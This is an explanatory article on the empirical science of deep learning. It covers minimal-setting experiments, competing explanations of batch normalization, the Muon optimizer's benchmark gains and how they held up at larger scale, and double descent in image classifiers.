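# The science of deep learning: studying phenomena in minimal settings

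## What it means to study deep learning as an empirical science

Deep learning, the branch of machine learning that uses neural networks with many layers, underlies modern image recognition, machine translation and large language models. Engineers know far more about how to build these systems than anyone knows about why they work. Some researchers try to explain them by proving theorems. Many more propose new methods and compare them on shared tasks, which improves the systems without necessarily explaining them. A smaller group studies networks roughly as physicists study materials. They look for behaviour that recurs, reproduce it in the simplest system that still shows it, explain it there, and then check whether the explanation holds in large networks.

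### How a network learns

A neural network is a mathematical function with adjustable numbers called parameters or weights. An input such as a photograph enters as a list of numbers. Each layer multiplies the list it receives by a table of weights and applies a simple nonlinear function to each result, such as one that turns negative values into zero. The results go to the next layer, and the last layer gives the answer, perhaps one score for "cat" and another for "dog". Each number a layer outputs comes from one unit, and the number of units is the layer's width.

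At first the weights are random and the answers are worthless. Training changes the weights with the help of examples whose right answers are known. The loss is a number that measures how wrong the network's outputs are, and training tries to lower it. Calculus supplies the gradient, which tells for every weight how fast the loss would rise if that weight grew slightly. A gradient step then moves every weight a little the other way. Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026), in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, write the rule like this:

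θₜ₊₁ = θₜ − η ∇L(θₜ)

Here θₜ is all the weights after t steps, L is the loss, ∇L is its gradient, and η is the learning rate, which sets the step size. If a weight is 3, its gradient is 2 and the learning rate is 0.1, the new weight is 2.8. Training repeats this thousands or millions of times, usually computing each gradient on a small random batch of examples, a method called stochastic gradient descent (SGD).

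People train a network to give good answers on new inputs, and a low loss on the training examples is only a means to that end. To measure how well the network does on new inputs, they hold some examples back as a test set. Training error is the share of training examples that the network gets wrong, and test error is the share of test examples that it gets wrong. A network overfits when it learns accidental features of its training examples, such as a watermark on most of the horse pictures, at the expense of the general pattern. Its training error is then low, but its test error is high.

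Nearly all large language models are transformers, a kind of network designed for sequences. The software cuts a text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each into a list of numbers. In each layer, a step called attention lets each position draw in information from earlier positions, with weights that depend on the content, and a small ordinary network then processes each position separately. The transformer finally gives a probability for every possible next token, and the loss is low when the actual next token had a high probability. After "The keys to the cabinet", for instance, attention can carry information forward from "keys", which makes "are" more probable than "is".

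### Phenomenon, minimal setting, benchmark, transfer

A phenomenon here means a behaviour of neural networks that recurs under stated conditions and that others can reproduce. For example, large image classifiers can fit a training set even after all its labels have been replaced with random ones. This finding refuted the hypothesis that networks do well on new data because they cannot fit random labels. The organizers of the Science of DL Workshop, a recent series of meetings on experimental method, list that refutation among the successes of their approach.

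A minimal setting is the simplest combination of data, network and training rule that still shows the phenomenon. *An Addendum to Alchemy* (Rahimi and Recht, 2017) discusses a two-layer network on which gradient descent does not settle into a minimum of the loss. A colleague objected that the problem's condition number, a measure of how unevenly it stretches different directions, was suspiciously high at 10²⁰. Rahimi and Recht cut it to 10⁵ and got similar behaviour. Because the system was so small, they could settle the objection by changing one number and running the experiment again.

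A finding from a minimal setting transfers if it also holds in larger or more realistic networks. For example, if gradient descent gets stuck in a two-layer network, more runs on that network cannot show whether it gets stuck for the same reason in a network that classifies real photographs.

A benchmark is a fixed task with a shared test and score for comparing methods. In ImageNet, the classic example, a model sorts photographs into a thousand categories and is scored on how many test photographs it classifies correctly. In benchmark-driven development, researchers propose a method and count it a success if it raises the score or reaches the same score with fewer resources. They often explain why the method works, but they don't have to.

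### Why experiment suits this object

Deep learning researchers can examine what they study more completely than most natural scientists can. Simon and colleagues list four ingredients of a deep learning system: the architecture (the layout of the network), the data, the task and the learning rule. Researchers specify all four explicitly, and they can record every weight, activation (the output of a unit), gradient and loss value during training. They can also remove a part and run the system again, which the field calls ablation. The psychologist and computer scientist Pat Langley recommended this early, calling it "lesions", a term he took from neuroscience. His editorial *Machine Learning as an Experimental Science* (1988) compares the degree of control in machine learning to that in physics and chemistry, as opposed to astronomy or sociology.

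Langley also gave the basic argument for artificial data: it lets researchers vary one property while holding the others fixed. Natural datasets don't allow this, though they do show that a method is relevant to the world. The best achievable accuracy on artificial data is also often known. Langley pointed out that if 30% of the labels are wrong by design, a learner that scores 69% is doing well. The same score would be hard to interpret on a natural dataset with an unknown amount of noise.

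In modern networks, both the initial weights and the order of examples are usually random, so repeated runs and statistical tests matter more than Langley's editorial suggested. He thought that complete control made them mostly unnecessary, with exceptions such as the order in which the learner sees its examples. Rahimi and Recht point to two reports from TensorFlow users in which a change in the order of adding up numbers sent gradient descent to a dramatically different solution. Forde and Paganini (2019), in *The Scientific Method in the Science of Machine Learning*, therefore want researchers to treat the outcome of a training run as a random variable and to account for everything else that might affect it, such as the dataset, initialization and optimizer (the exact update rule). They find it plausible, though they give no count, that many claimed records come from experiments too noisy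 to detect the claimed improvement. The need for repeated runs is also a practical reason to study small networks, because a researcher can train a tiny network hundreds of times but a large language model perhaps only once.

In *Incentivizing Empirical Science in Machine Learning*, Nakkiran and Belkin (2022) name two obstacles to studying deep learning through proofs. The first is that the behaviour of real networks in training is too complex for current tools of formal analysis. The second, which they call the definitional barrier, is that a theorem about classifying photographs would have to specify the distribution they come from, and nobody has a formal definition of "natural images" or "natural language". Experimenters can get around this barrier by trying many datasets that everyone agrees are natural. They can also use artificial data, because they know exactly how it was generated,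 but then someone has to show that it shares the relevant structure with real data.

In 1989 the computer scientist Tony Hoare wrote that experiments on computers "are not even science, because it is impossible to generalize from their results". Nakkiran and Belkin quote him as an example of an attitude they still meet, and reply that cell biology and plate tectonics made progress without formal definitions. Their reply is fair but incomplete, because Hoare had a point about any single experiment. One training run on one dataset is evidence only about that run. A better reply is a regularity found in one network that also appears in networks other people built for other purposes. Researchers have to check case by case whether deep learning has such regularities.

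### What counts as a result

Researchers who aren't aiming for a higher score need another way to judge papers. Nakkiran and Belkin wrote their proposal because they thought the large conferences had none. In their account, reviewers asked experimental papers for either a practical improvement or a theorem. Nakkiran and Belkin proposed a separate subject area with its own best-paper award. Its main criterion is that a paper's primary motivation is to understand rather than to improve. Papers may study systems that nobody will ever use, as long as those systems are instructive.

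Nakkiran and Belkin call an experiment surprising if a reasonable fraction of experts would predict its result wrongly, where "reasonable" means something closer to 20% than to 99%. They depart from the philosopher Thomas Kuhn, who tied surprise to a conflict with a science's dominant paradigm, because they think deep learning has no dominant paradigm. They also offer reviewers a thought experiment. If most experts could be persuaded of the result and could equally be persuaded of its opposite, the paper deserves publication because it removes an inconsistency in what people believe.

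This seems a sensible rule for deciding what to publish. As a measure of scientific value it is weaker, since experts can be wrong about trivial things as well, and the definition makes surprise a fact about the experts at a given date. Nakkiran and Belkin do not rest everything on it, and surprising experiments are only one of the five types of paper they describe:

- A surprising experiment can stand alone, with or without an explanation.
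- An empirical conjecture gathers several experiments under one general claim and states where it should hold. Their model is Kepler, whose laws summarized Tycho Brahe's observations long before Newton explained them. The ideal is a "theorem without a proof", precise enough that someone could in principle prove it.
- A refinement takes a known phenomenon and extends its scope, makes the claim more precise, finds a counterexample, or isolates the cause by simplifying the experiment.
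- Formalized intuition turns something "everybody knows", such as that deep networks learn good representations of their data, into definitions that an experiment can test. The outcome may surprise no one.
- A new measurement provides an instrument, as the microscope did for biology. Their example is feature visualization, a technique for inspecting what the parts of an image network respond to.

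Most work in minimal settings is a kind of refinement that isolates causes. It often leads to an empirical conjecture, and sometimes to a theorem about the small system.

Jamie Simon, a researcher at UC Berkeley and the company Imbue and first author of the 2026 paper with the four ingredients, describes the method more briefly in two steps: figure something out, then check that it is right. The steps call for different habits, and a project can easily stop after the first. Researchers can figure something out through guesswork, toy examples and staring at plots, but checking it requires a prediction that could fail, preferably one they committed to in advance. Forde and Paganini similarly distinguish "explorimentation", or poking around to see what happens, which they accept in the early stages, from testing hypotheses formed before the data are collected. They cite a study of 127 reports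 in biomedicine and psychology with plans registered in advance, 61% of which published negative results. Nobody has a comparable figure for deep learning, but this one gives some idea of how often a reasonable-sounding hypothesis fails when the researcher can no longer adjust it.

### How the programme developed

None of these ideas began with deep learning. Langley had already argued in his editorial that experiments are worthwhile only as far as they show how learning mechanisms work and why they succeed or fail. The field adopted the part about measuring performance, but in 2006 Drummond complained in *Machine Learning as an Experimental Science (Revisited)* that it had ignored most of the rest. He called the usual experiment a "bake-off", in which researchers train two algorithms on some datasets from a public collection, reduce the performance of each to a single number, run a significance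 test, and declare the one with more wins the winner. He also doubted that the datasets resembled the world. One collection of DNA sequences had equal numbers of positive and negative examples, whereas the ratio in real DNA is something like one to twenty.

The complaint reached a much larger audience in December 2017, when Ali Rahimi compared machine learning to alchemy while accepting an award at the NIPS conference for earlier work with Benjamin Recht. In *My take on Ali Rahimi's "Test of Time" award talk at NIPS*, Yann LeCun called the comparison insulting and wrong, and argued that in the history of technology, working artifacts have almost always come before the theory. The two sides disagreed less than their tone suggests. In their addendum, Rahimi and Recht explained that by rigor they meant better experiments more than additional theory, and that they did not want invention to slow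 down. They objected to empirical work reduced to beating benchmarks or "trying things until they work". LeCun may well be right that the artifact usually comes first, but that is no reason to skip controlled experiments afterwards.

Workshops then brought together researchers working on this programme. In 2019 the organizers of ICML's *Identifying and Understanding Deep Learning Phenomena*, including Rahimi, asked for work that isolates a phenomenon, describes it quantitatively, and replicates or falsifies it. They wanted tests of common beliefs such as "SGD navigates out of local minima". That December, Levent Sagun and the other organizers of *Science meets Engineering of Deep Learning* (2019) invited practitioners to bring puzzles from their daily work, reduced to the simplest setup that still produced them, which is almost the definition of a minimal setting. A workshop on scientific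 methods followed at NeurIPS in December 2024. Its second edition, ICLR's *Workshop on Scientific Methods for Understanding Deep Learning* (2026), took place in Rio de Janeiro in April 2026. The organizers, including Simon, still described the approach as "largely underexplored". They also ran a challenge for papers that use scientific understanding to improve models, so understanding and improvement are less separate than Nakkiran and Belkin made them.

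### What to ask of each case

Four questions help in judging any study of this kind. What did the researchers observe, and under which conditions does it recur? What did they simplify away, such as real data, network depth or the randomness of training, to get a system they could analyse? Which part of the behaviour did they explain, rather than just reproduce on a smaller scale? And what held when someone checked larger models? Good answers to the first three questions don't guarantee a good answer to the last, because an explanation can be correct for a two-layer network while a large model shows the same behaviour for a different reason.

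## Batch normalization and Muon: two methods developed on benchmarks

Researchers developed batch normalization (2015) and Muon (2024) to train networks faster. Batch normalization is an extra operation inside the network, and Muon is an optimizer. Each performed well on a public benchmark and was then quickly adopted. Researchers still disagree about why either method works and about how much Muon helps.

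### Batch normalization on ImageNet

Ioffe and Szegedy (2015), in *Batch Normalization*, proposed to standardize the numbers that flow between the layers of a network. Take one unit and a batch of m training examples. Before its nonlinearity, the unit computes one number per example, x₁ to xₘ, with mean μ and variance σ². Batch normalization replaces each of them as follows:

x̂ᵢ = (xᵢ − μ) / √(σ² + ε)

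yᵢ = γx̂ᵢ + β

The tiny constant ε prevents division by zero. Training adjusts γ and β along with the weights, so the network can still give the unit any mean and spread. If four photographs produce the values 2, 4, 6 and 8, the mean and the variance are both 5, and the normalized values are about −1.34, −0.45, 0.45 and 1.34. The values 20, 40, 60 and 80 would give the same result. After training, fixed averages replace μ and σ², so the output for one photograph doesn't depend on which others are in the batch.

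The gradient must account for the normalization. In early experiments, Ioffe and Szegedy computed the statistics outside the gradient step, and the model blew up. In a simple example they give, gradient descent raises a constant that the layer adds to its output, and the normalization subtracts it again, so the constant keeps growing while the loss does not change.

They tested the method on ImageNet with a variant of Inception, an image classifier with 13.6 million parameters:

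| Network | Training steps to reach 72.2% accuracy | Best accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Inception | 31.0 million | 72.2% |
| Inception with batch normalization only | 13.3 million | 72.7% |
| With further changes and 5 times the learning rate | 2.1 million | 73.0% |
| With further changes and 30 times the learning rate | 2.7 million | 74.8% |

The paper's best-known number, the same accuracy in 14 times fewer steps, comes from comparing the first row with the third. Batch normalization alone accounts for a factor of about 2.3. The remaining factor of six came with the higher learning rate and other changes. For example, Ioffe and Szegedy removed dropout (randomly switching off units during training to limit overfitting), weakened the penalty on large weights, shuffled the examples more thoroughly and distorted the photographs less. They report that the shuffling improved accuracy by about 1%,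 but they don't give separate figures for most of the other changes. The higher learning rate seems to depend on batch normalization, because the original Inception's weights grew until they overflowed when it was trained at five times the usual rate.

Six such networks together reached a test error of 4.82% when the right answer only had to be among the top five guesses. The best earlier result was 4.94%. The method was also fast, and it added two parameters per unit.

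### The covariate-shift explanation

In statistics, covariate shift is a change in the distribution of a learning system's inputs. Each layer of a network learns from the outputs of the layers below it, and those outputs change at every step because the lower weights change. Ioffe and Szegedy called this internal covariate shift and argued that it slows training, since the upper layers have to keep readjusting. Batch normalization fixes the mean and variance of each unit's output, which on their account removes much of the problem.

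Their direct evidence came from a much smaller network, with three hidden layers of 100 units, trained to recognize handwritten digits. They plotted the distribution of inputs to one typical unit during training. It shifted without batch normalization and stayed fairly steady with it. The normalized network also learned faster, but the experiment doesn't show that the steadier inputs were the cause.

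Other researchers soon treated the explanation as settled. *Normalization Propagation* (2016), which proposed a competing method, credited the 2015 paper with identifying "an important problem" and attributed the jump in performance to solving it.

Lipton and Steinhardt (2018), in *Troubling Trends in Machine Learning Scholarship*, objected to this habit across the field. *The State of AI Ethics Report (June 2020)* (2020) summarizes their four complaints: researchers fail to separate speculation from explanation, fail to identify where their gains come from, use mathematics to impress rather than clarify, and misuse language, for instance by giving new meanings to established technical terms. Internal covariate shift closely fits the first complaint, because its technical name and plausible story made it easy to mistake for a finding. Ioffe and Rahimi both commented on a draft of Lipton and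 Steinhardt's article. Rahimi's alchemy speech had started the argument about rigor half a year earlier.

### Putting the shift back in

Santurkar, Tsipras and colleagues (2018), in *How Does Batch Normalization Help Optimization?*, tested the explanation by restoring the shifts in layer inputs that batch normalization was supposed to remove. They trained a standard image network on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories. After each normalization layer, they added random noise to every unit's output, drawing the noise's nonzero mean and its variance afresh at every training step. The distribution of each layer's inputs therefore shifted constantly, and by more than in a network without normalization.

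The noisy network trained almost as fast as the one with ordinary batch normalization, and much faster than the plain one. If stable inputs caused the speedup, the noise should have removed it.

One possible objection is that the next normalization layer subtracts the mean again, so it can undo part of the shift before it does any harm. The plain network has no such layer, which might also be why the same noise stopped it from training at all. Santurkar and colleagues partly answered this objection with a second test, which used a broader definition of the shift. They computed a layer's gradient, updated all the layers below it, and computed the gradient again. If updates to the lower layers keep changing what the layer has to learn, the two gradients should differ, and batch normalization should bring them closer together. In their measurements, it often moved them further apart.

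The clearest case was a minimal setting, a 25-layer network without nonlinearities, trained on 1,000 artificial examples with exact gradients rather than random batches. Without normalization, this network had almost no internal covariate shift by the new measure. With normalization, the gradients before and after the update were nearly uncorrelated, but the network reached a much better loss. These two tests make it hard to maintain that batch normalization works by reducing internal covariate shift, at least in either of the two senses anyone has measured.

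### The smoother-loss alternative

Santurkar and colleagues proposed instead that batch normalization makes the loss smoother. If the gradient changes abruptly near the current weights, a large step along it can increase the loss, so training has to use small steps. On a smoother loss, the gradient stays accurate over a longer distance, so training can safely use larger learning rates. They measured how much the gradient changed as they moved the weights along it. Early in training, it changed nearly a hundred times as much in the network without batch normalization as in the network with it.

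They also proved a bound. Let g be the list of gradients of the loss with respect to one unit's m values in a plain network, and ĝ the same list after someone inserts a batch normalization layer there. Then:

‖ĝ‖² ≤ (γ²/σ²) · (‖g‖² − (1/m)(Σgᵢ)² − (1/m)(Σgᵢx̂ᵢ)²)

The left side measures how steeply the loss can change with the unit's output. The two subtracted terms are squares, so they can only lower the bound. The factor in front lowers it further if the unit's natural spread σ is larger than γ, and raises it if σ is smaller.

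The theorem covers one added layer at one moment in training, with γ and β held constant, whereas real networks have many such layers and train both parameters. Santurkar and colleagues also left residual networks, a widely used design with shortcuts around layers, out of their experiments because the shortcuts seem to bring similar benefits and would have confused the comparison. The evidence for smoothness is a weaker kind than the evidence against covariate shift. In the noise experiment, they changed the suspected cause and observed the effect on training. For smoothness, they mostly showed that it accompanies fast training, the sort of evidence that had misled people about covariate shift.

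Santurkar and colleagues also tried other ways of normalizing, which divide by a different measure of size. These smoothed the loss about as much as batch normalization and trained about as fast, and one of them beat it in the 25-layer linear network, although all of them let the input distributions shift more than in a plain network. This gives some support to the smoothness account. It also suggests that using the mean and variance in particular wasn't essential, and Santurkar and colleagues write that the method's benefit might be "somewhat serendipitous".

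Later writers have kept the smoothness account in a modest form. *The Modern Mathematics of Deep Learning* (2021), a survey, describes the original aim as reducing "so-called" internal covariate shift, and restricts the smoothing result to certain situations, for instance when γ is smaller than σ. The 2015 paper already contained another partial explanation, which follows from the formula. Doubling all of a unit's incoming weights leaves its normalized output unchanged and halves the gradient for those weights. Large weights therefore change less at each step, which helps counteract a high learning rate. Santurkar and colleagues also cite a proof by Kohler and others that, in some simple settings, training is faster when it adjusts the length and the direction of the weights separately, as batch normalization in effect allows. These explanations are compatible, and finding out how much each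 contributes would take an experiment that separates them.

### What Muon does to a gradient

Muon changes the optimizer rather than the network. The usual optimizer for language models is AdamW. It keeps running averages of each weight's gradient and squared gradient, and divides the first by the square root of the second, so weights with small gradients move about as far as weights with large ones. AdamW also shrinks all weights slightly at each step (weight decay). It handles each weight separately, as if the weights were one long list.

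The weights of a layer form a table, however, or in mathematical terms a matrix. Any matrix M can be written as UΣVᵀ, which means a rotation (possibly with a reflection), then a stretch along perpendicular directions, then another rotation. The stretch factors, listed in Σ, are the singular values. Jordan, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Muon*, built an optimizer around them. Each step has three parts:

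1. Add the new gradient G to a fading sum of the earlier ones, the momentum: Mₜ = 0.95 Mₜ₋₁ + Gₜ.
2. Keep the rotations of Mₜ but make all its singular values roughly equal, which gives Oₜ ≈ UVᵀ.
3. Move the weights: Wₜ = Wₜ₋₁ − ηOₜ.

If the momentum is a 2×2 diagonal matrix with entries 10 and 0.1, plain gradient descent would move the weights 100 times as far in the first direction as in the second. Muon replaces both singular values with 1, which turns the matrix into the identity, so the weights move equally far in both directions.

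AdamW would do much the same in this example, because the two directions happen to coincide with individual weights. If the directions are turned by 45 degrees, the momentum becomes a matrix with 5.05 on the diagonal and 4.95 off it. Muon still returns the identity, but AdamW's first step divides each entry by its absolute value, which leaves a matrix of four ones. That matrix has singular values 2 and 0, so the update loses the weak direction.

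Computing U, Σ and V exactly is slow on the chips used for training, so Muon uses a shortcut, the Newton–Schulz iteration. It scales the momentum down so that no singular value exceeds 1, calls the result X, and repeats the following operation five times:

X ← aX + b(XXᵀ)X + c(XXᵀ)²X, with a = 3.4445, b = −4.7750, c = 2.0315

This needs only matrix multiplications, which the chips do fast. Each step leaves U and V unchanged and turns each singular value s into as + bs³ + cs⁵. In the example, the singular values start at about 1 and 0.01. Over successive steps, the small one becomes 0.034, 0.12, 0.40, 1.09 and finally 0.70. The large one moves between about 0.7 and 1.1 and also ends at 0.70. The result is 0.7 times the identity, and adjusting the learning rate can compensate for the factor of 0.7. In practice, Muon trains only the matrices in the hidden layers, while AdamW trains the rest,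 such as the table that turns tokens into numbers.

### The NanoGPT speedrun

Muon became known through a public contest, the NanoGPT speedrun. In early 2024 the researcher Andrej Karpathy published code for training the smallest version of GPT-2, a language model with 124 million parameters. According to *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months*, training took the equivalent of 45 minutes on eight H100 chips and reached a loss of 3.28. Speedrun contestants try to reach that loss, measured on held-out web text, in the least time on fixed hardware. They may change the architecture and the training procedure, as long as the model uses at most 124 million active parameters.

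Muon improved the record by a factor of 1.35, according to its package page by Jordan and colleagues. It also cut the record for a CIFAR-10 speedrun from 3.3 to 2.6 seconds on one A100 chip. The contest is useful for judging optimizers because a new entry has to beat a record that others have worked hard to tune, and anyone can rerun the code.

By January 2025, more than a dozen changes, including Muon, had cut the NanoGPT record to 3 minutes. *modded nanoGPT WR* (2026) describes how three Yale students brought it down to 81.2 seconds in May 2026 as part of a course. After dozens of failed experiments, they found that an adjustable gate in the attention layers let them drop 30 training steps, which saved 0.6 seconds. In June, Wang (2026), posting as *@ypwang61*, reported lowering the record from 79.7 to 77.34 seconds, which is about 35 times faster than the original 45 minutes.

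AI agents now compete as well. METR (2026), an organization that evaluates AI systems, counted four recent records credited to them by April 2026. Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026) describes two coding agents on a separate track, where contestants may change little besides the optimizer, its schedules and the initialization, and are scored on the number of steps. In two weeks and about 10,000 runs, the agents reduced the count from the human record of 2,990 steps to 2,930. This 2% improvement is a good example of what search can do without a theory.

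The speedrun can't show whether a trick still works in a model a thousand times larger. *measuring the dark energy of ai progress*, an analysis of the contest, makes this point and adds that contestants exploit quirks of the benchmark.

### How the gain fared at scale

The Chinese lab Moonshot ran the first large test of Muon, reported in *Muon is Scalable for LLM Training* (Liu, Su and colleagues, 2025). Muon's advantage shrank when the researchers trained larger models on more text. The weights and layer outputs kept growing until they exceeded the range that the number format could represent precisely. The researchers added weight decay, which the original Muon lacked. They also noticed that the average size of Muon's update depends on the shape of the matrix (for A rows and B columns, it is √(1/max(A, B))), so they rescaled the update to match the size of AdamW's.

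With these repairs they trained models of 0.4 to 1.5 billion parameters and found that Muon matched AdamW with about 52% of the computation. They had searched for good AdamW settings and reused them for Muon, so the tuning favoured AdamW. In their fitted curves, however, loss falls with computation C as C^−0.052 for Muon and as C^−0.054 for AdamW, so the curves slowly converge. The difference between the exponents is too small to rely on, but it doesn't suggest that Muon's advantage grows with scale.

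They then trained Moonlight, a model with 16 billion parameters, using Muon, and trained another version with AdamW for comparison. After 1.2 trillion tokens, the Muon version solved 37.2% of the problems in a programming test, and the AdamW version solved 29.3%. Their scores on a broad knowledge test were nearly equal, at 60.4% for Muon and 60.2% for AdamW, and the Muon version scored lower on one reasoning test.

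Wen, Hall and colleagues (2025), in *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*, suspected that many new optimizers had beaten badly tuned baselines. A popular recipe for training models of about 100 million parameters uses a learning rate taken from GPT-3. They showed that changing this one number made AdamW up to twice as fast, the same speedup claimed for several new optimizers.

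Wen and colleagues then compared eleven optimizers, including AdamW, on models from 0.1 to 1.2 billion parameters. For the smaller models, they tuned every setting of every optimizer, changing one at a time until nothing improved. They measured speedup in data, so an optimizer has a speedup of 1.4 if AdamW would need 1.4 times as many tokens to reach the same loss. Muon and other optimizers that treat weights as matrices came out ahead, but their speedup was at most 1.4 for the smallest models and fell to about 1.1 at 1.2 billion parameters, where it no longer produced better scores on downstream tests. They predicted by extrapolation that Muon would end up slightly behind AdamW at 7 billion parameters.

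They also explain how less careful studies go wrong. Optimizers need different settings, so comparing them all with the same settings is unfair. Rankings can flip late in a run, when the learning rate falls, so a comparison halfway through can put the wrong optimizer first.

The decline with size is the most disputed part. *Hyperparameter Transfer Enables Consistent Gains of Matrix-Preconditioned Optimizers Across Scales* (2025) reports a steady speedup of about 1.4 over well-tuned AdamW from 190 million to 1.4 billion parameters, provided that the learning rate and weight decay are scaled correctly with the network's width (a later section covers how). If so, the gain would have shrunk at least partly because the settings suited the small models better than the large ones. That is possible, since Wen and colleagues extrapolated the settings for 1.2 billion parameters from smaller models,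 and the full search they used to check the extrapolation was for AdamW. *Practical Efficiency of Muon for Pretraining* (2025) reports a gain nearer the low end, with Muon needing 10–15% fewer tokens to reach the same loss. It also found that the advantage held or grew as the batches became larger.

Batch size matters because a larger batch lets more chips work at the same time. In July 2026, Khona, Vavre and colleagues at NVIDIA published the largest of these comparisons, *SOAP, Muon, and Beyond*. They trained models with 30 and 72 billion parameters, of which 3 and 8 billion are active for any one token. Muon matched or beat AdamW at the usual batch size of 25 million tokens, and it kept working at larger batches, where AdamW got worse. The benchmark scores were mixed. The 72-billion-parameter model trained with Muon at double the usual batch size averaged 63.5% on programming tests and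 80.8% on mathematics, while the one trained with AdamW at the usual batch size averaged 59.0% and 84.0%.

These runs don't support the prediction that Muon would fall behind at 7 billion parameters, but they don't cleanly refute it either, because the architecture and batch sizes were different and Khona and colleagues carried learning rates over from one optimizer to another instead of tuning each from scratch. Both studies found that SOAP, a related optimizer that needs more compute, can be slightly better than Muon. Wen and colleagues found this when there was a lot of data per parameter.

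The evidence suggests that Muon improves on a well-tuned AdamW by a factor of between 1.1 and 1.4, and by more when batches are very large. The early figure of two looks too high as a general estimate. Even a 10% gain is worth having when a training run costs millions of dollars. Muon now ships with PyTorch, a deep learning library, with a choice between the original scaling of the update and Moonshot's.

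### Why Muon might work

The informal explanation is that a few strong directions dominate ordinary updates, and that Muon lets the network learn in the weak ones too. Liu and colleagues checked whether the trained weights fit this explanation. In over 90% of the weight matrices, the singular values were more evenly spread after training with Muon than with AdamW. The check is reasonable but weak, because an optimizer that equalizes the singular values of every update would almost certainly make those of the weights somewhat more even.

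A more mathematical account derives Muon from a limit on the size of each update. Among all updates whose largest singular value is at most η, the one that lowers the loss most, according to the current gradient, is −ηUVᵀ, which is Muon without momentum. If the limit applies to each entry of the matrix instead, the best update moves every weight by η in the direction that lowers the loss, which is close to what AdamW does. Limiting the largest singular value limits how much a layer's output can change for an input of a given length, which seems sensible. But the derivation only shows which problem Muon solves, not whether solving it makes real networks train faster.

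Several researchers have tried to explain when Muon works better than plain gradient descent. *Preconditioning Benefits of Spectral Orthogonalization in Muon* (2026) reviews their work, including a comparison of single steps by Davis and Drusvyatskiy. They found that a Muon-style step lowers the loss more when the gradient has a higher rank (more independent directions) than the layer's inputs. *Understanding the Mechanisms of Fast Hyperparameter Transfer* (2025) found that when a small language model was trained with Muon, the decrease in loss came from more directions, each contributing less, but the total decrease was larger.

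*Spectral Allocation* (2026) also credits Muon's speed to how it divides its update among the directions, and uses the idea to build a modified version, which it compares with tuned Muon on models of up to a billion parameters. In *Delving into Muon and Beyond*, Qi, Chen and colleagues (2026) conclude that Muon is effective but not universally superior. They replaced each singular value s of the update with s^p, where p = 1 leaves the update unchanged and p = 0 gives Muon, and also tried values in between. Compressing the singular values made plain momentum much more stable, but fully equalizing them did not consistently beat Adam (AdamW's predecessor).

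Some of the latest theory on Muon uses minimal settings. Rhee, Simon and Karkada studied it in matrix factorization, where the task is to write one matrix as the product of others, and found that it avoids the plateaus that otherwise slow training. *Muon Learns Facts Better* (2026) analyses how the optimizer stores facts. *Muon in Associative Memory Learning* (2026) uses a simple linear model that learns to link items in pairs, and predicts that Muon's loss falls faster than SGD's as the amount of data grows. The paper finds the same pattern in a small language model of about 100 million parameters, with the learning rate tuned separately for each amount of data. However, this comparison is with SGD, while people who train large models are choosing between Muon and AdamW.

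## Double descent: from image classifiers to linear regression

Batch normalization and Muon help a network fit its training examples faster, but they don't explain why a network that fits those examples perfectly should also do well on new ones. Textbooks used to warn that it usually won't. A simple experiment in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (Zhang, Bengio and colleagues, 2016) made the puzzle much sharper.

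### Networks that can memorize anything

Zhang and colleagues trained several networks on CIFAR-10, first with the true labels and then with a random label for every training photograph. They kept all the training settings the same. These are their results without weight decay or distorted copies of the photographs:

| Network | Parameters | Test accuracy, true labels | Training accuracy, random labels | Test accuracy, random labels |
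|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small Inception | 1.65 million | 85.75% | 100% | 9.78% |
| Small AlexNet | 1.39 million | 76.07% | 99.82% | 9.86% |
| Plain network, three hidden layers | 1.74 million | 52.39% | 100% | 10.48% |

Fitting the random labels took only a small constant factor longer than fitting the true ones. The networks could even fit labels when pure noise replaced the photographs. On ImageNet, a larger Inception network fit 95.2% of about a million random labels drawn from a thousand categories.

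The classical explanation of generalization relies on a limit to what a family of models can fit. Rademacher complexity, for example, measures how well the best member of the family can match labels chosen by coin flips. If it is low, test error must be close to training error. For these networks it is presumably near its maximum, so it gives no useful guarantee. Nor can the explanation be that training only ever reaches a small, simple part of the family. As *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) points out, training would then have failed on random labels, and it didn't. The same network and training procedure can reach 86% or 10% test accuracy depending on the labels, so an explanation has to involve the data as well.

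Regularization, meaning any measure that discourages overfitting, doesn't supply the missing explanation either. With weight decay and randomly cropped photographs, the small Inception reached 89.05% on the true labels, only about three points more than without them.

When Zhang and colleagues randomized only some of the labels, the networks still fitted every label, and test error rose gradually with the share of wrong labels. A model that fits noise exactly and still predicts well shows what researchers call benign overfitting.

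### A peak where the model barely fits

In the usual textbook picture, test error follows a U-shaped curve as model size increases. Very small models have high bias, meaning they systematically miss part of the pattern. Larger ones have high variance, meaning their predictions depend heavily on which examples were in the training set. The best size lies in between. Belkin, Hsu and colleagues (2018), in *Reconciling modern machine learning practice and the bias-variance trade-off*, extended the curve past the interpolation threshold, the smallest size at which a model can fit every training example exactly. Test error peaked at the threshold and then fell again, a shape they named double descent.

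Their clearest case was a two-layer network whose first layer keeps its random initial weights, so training adjusts only the last layer. They trained it on 10,000 handwritten digits. Test error peaked at 10,000 random features, where the network had no predictive ability. With more features, test error fell below the lowest value any small model had reached.

Belkin and colleagues saw a similar curve when they trained both layers, this time on 4,000 digits. With ten outputs per digit, the threshold was about 40,000 parameters, or roughly 50 hidden units. By the same rule, the threshold for ImageNet would be about a billion parameters, more than many networks trained on it had. They considered the old U-shaped curve the better guide for those networks.

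In *Deep Double Descent* (2019), Nakkiran, Kaplun and colleagues looked for the effect in more modern networks. They varied the widths of an 18-layer residual network and a five-layer convolutional network (which applies the same small filters all over an image), and the size of a translation transformer. They trained the residual networks for 4,000 epochs, or passes through the training set, and mislabeled up to 20% of the training images.

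On CIFAR-10 with clean labels, the residual networks' test error levelled off near the threshold. With wrong labels, it peaked instead, and the peak shifted towards larger networks because noisier labels take a larger network to fit. On CIFAR-100, which has a hundred categories, test error peaked even with clean labels. The transformers' test error also peaked without label noise. *Class-wise Activation Unravelling the Engima of Deep Double Descent* (2024) also finds that noise strengthens the peak, and concludes that the peak is not universal in deep learning.

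Nakkiran and colleagues used effective model complexity to unify these results. They defined it as the largest number of examples a training procedure can fit with almost no error. The peak should appear where this number is close to the size of the training set. Longer training raises this number, so the test error of a single large network can fall, rise and fall again during training. They observed this pattern with noisy labels, but not in any of the noise-free settings they checked.

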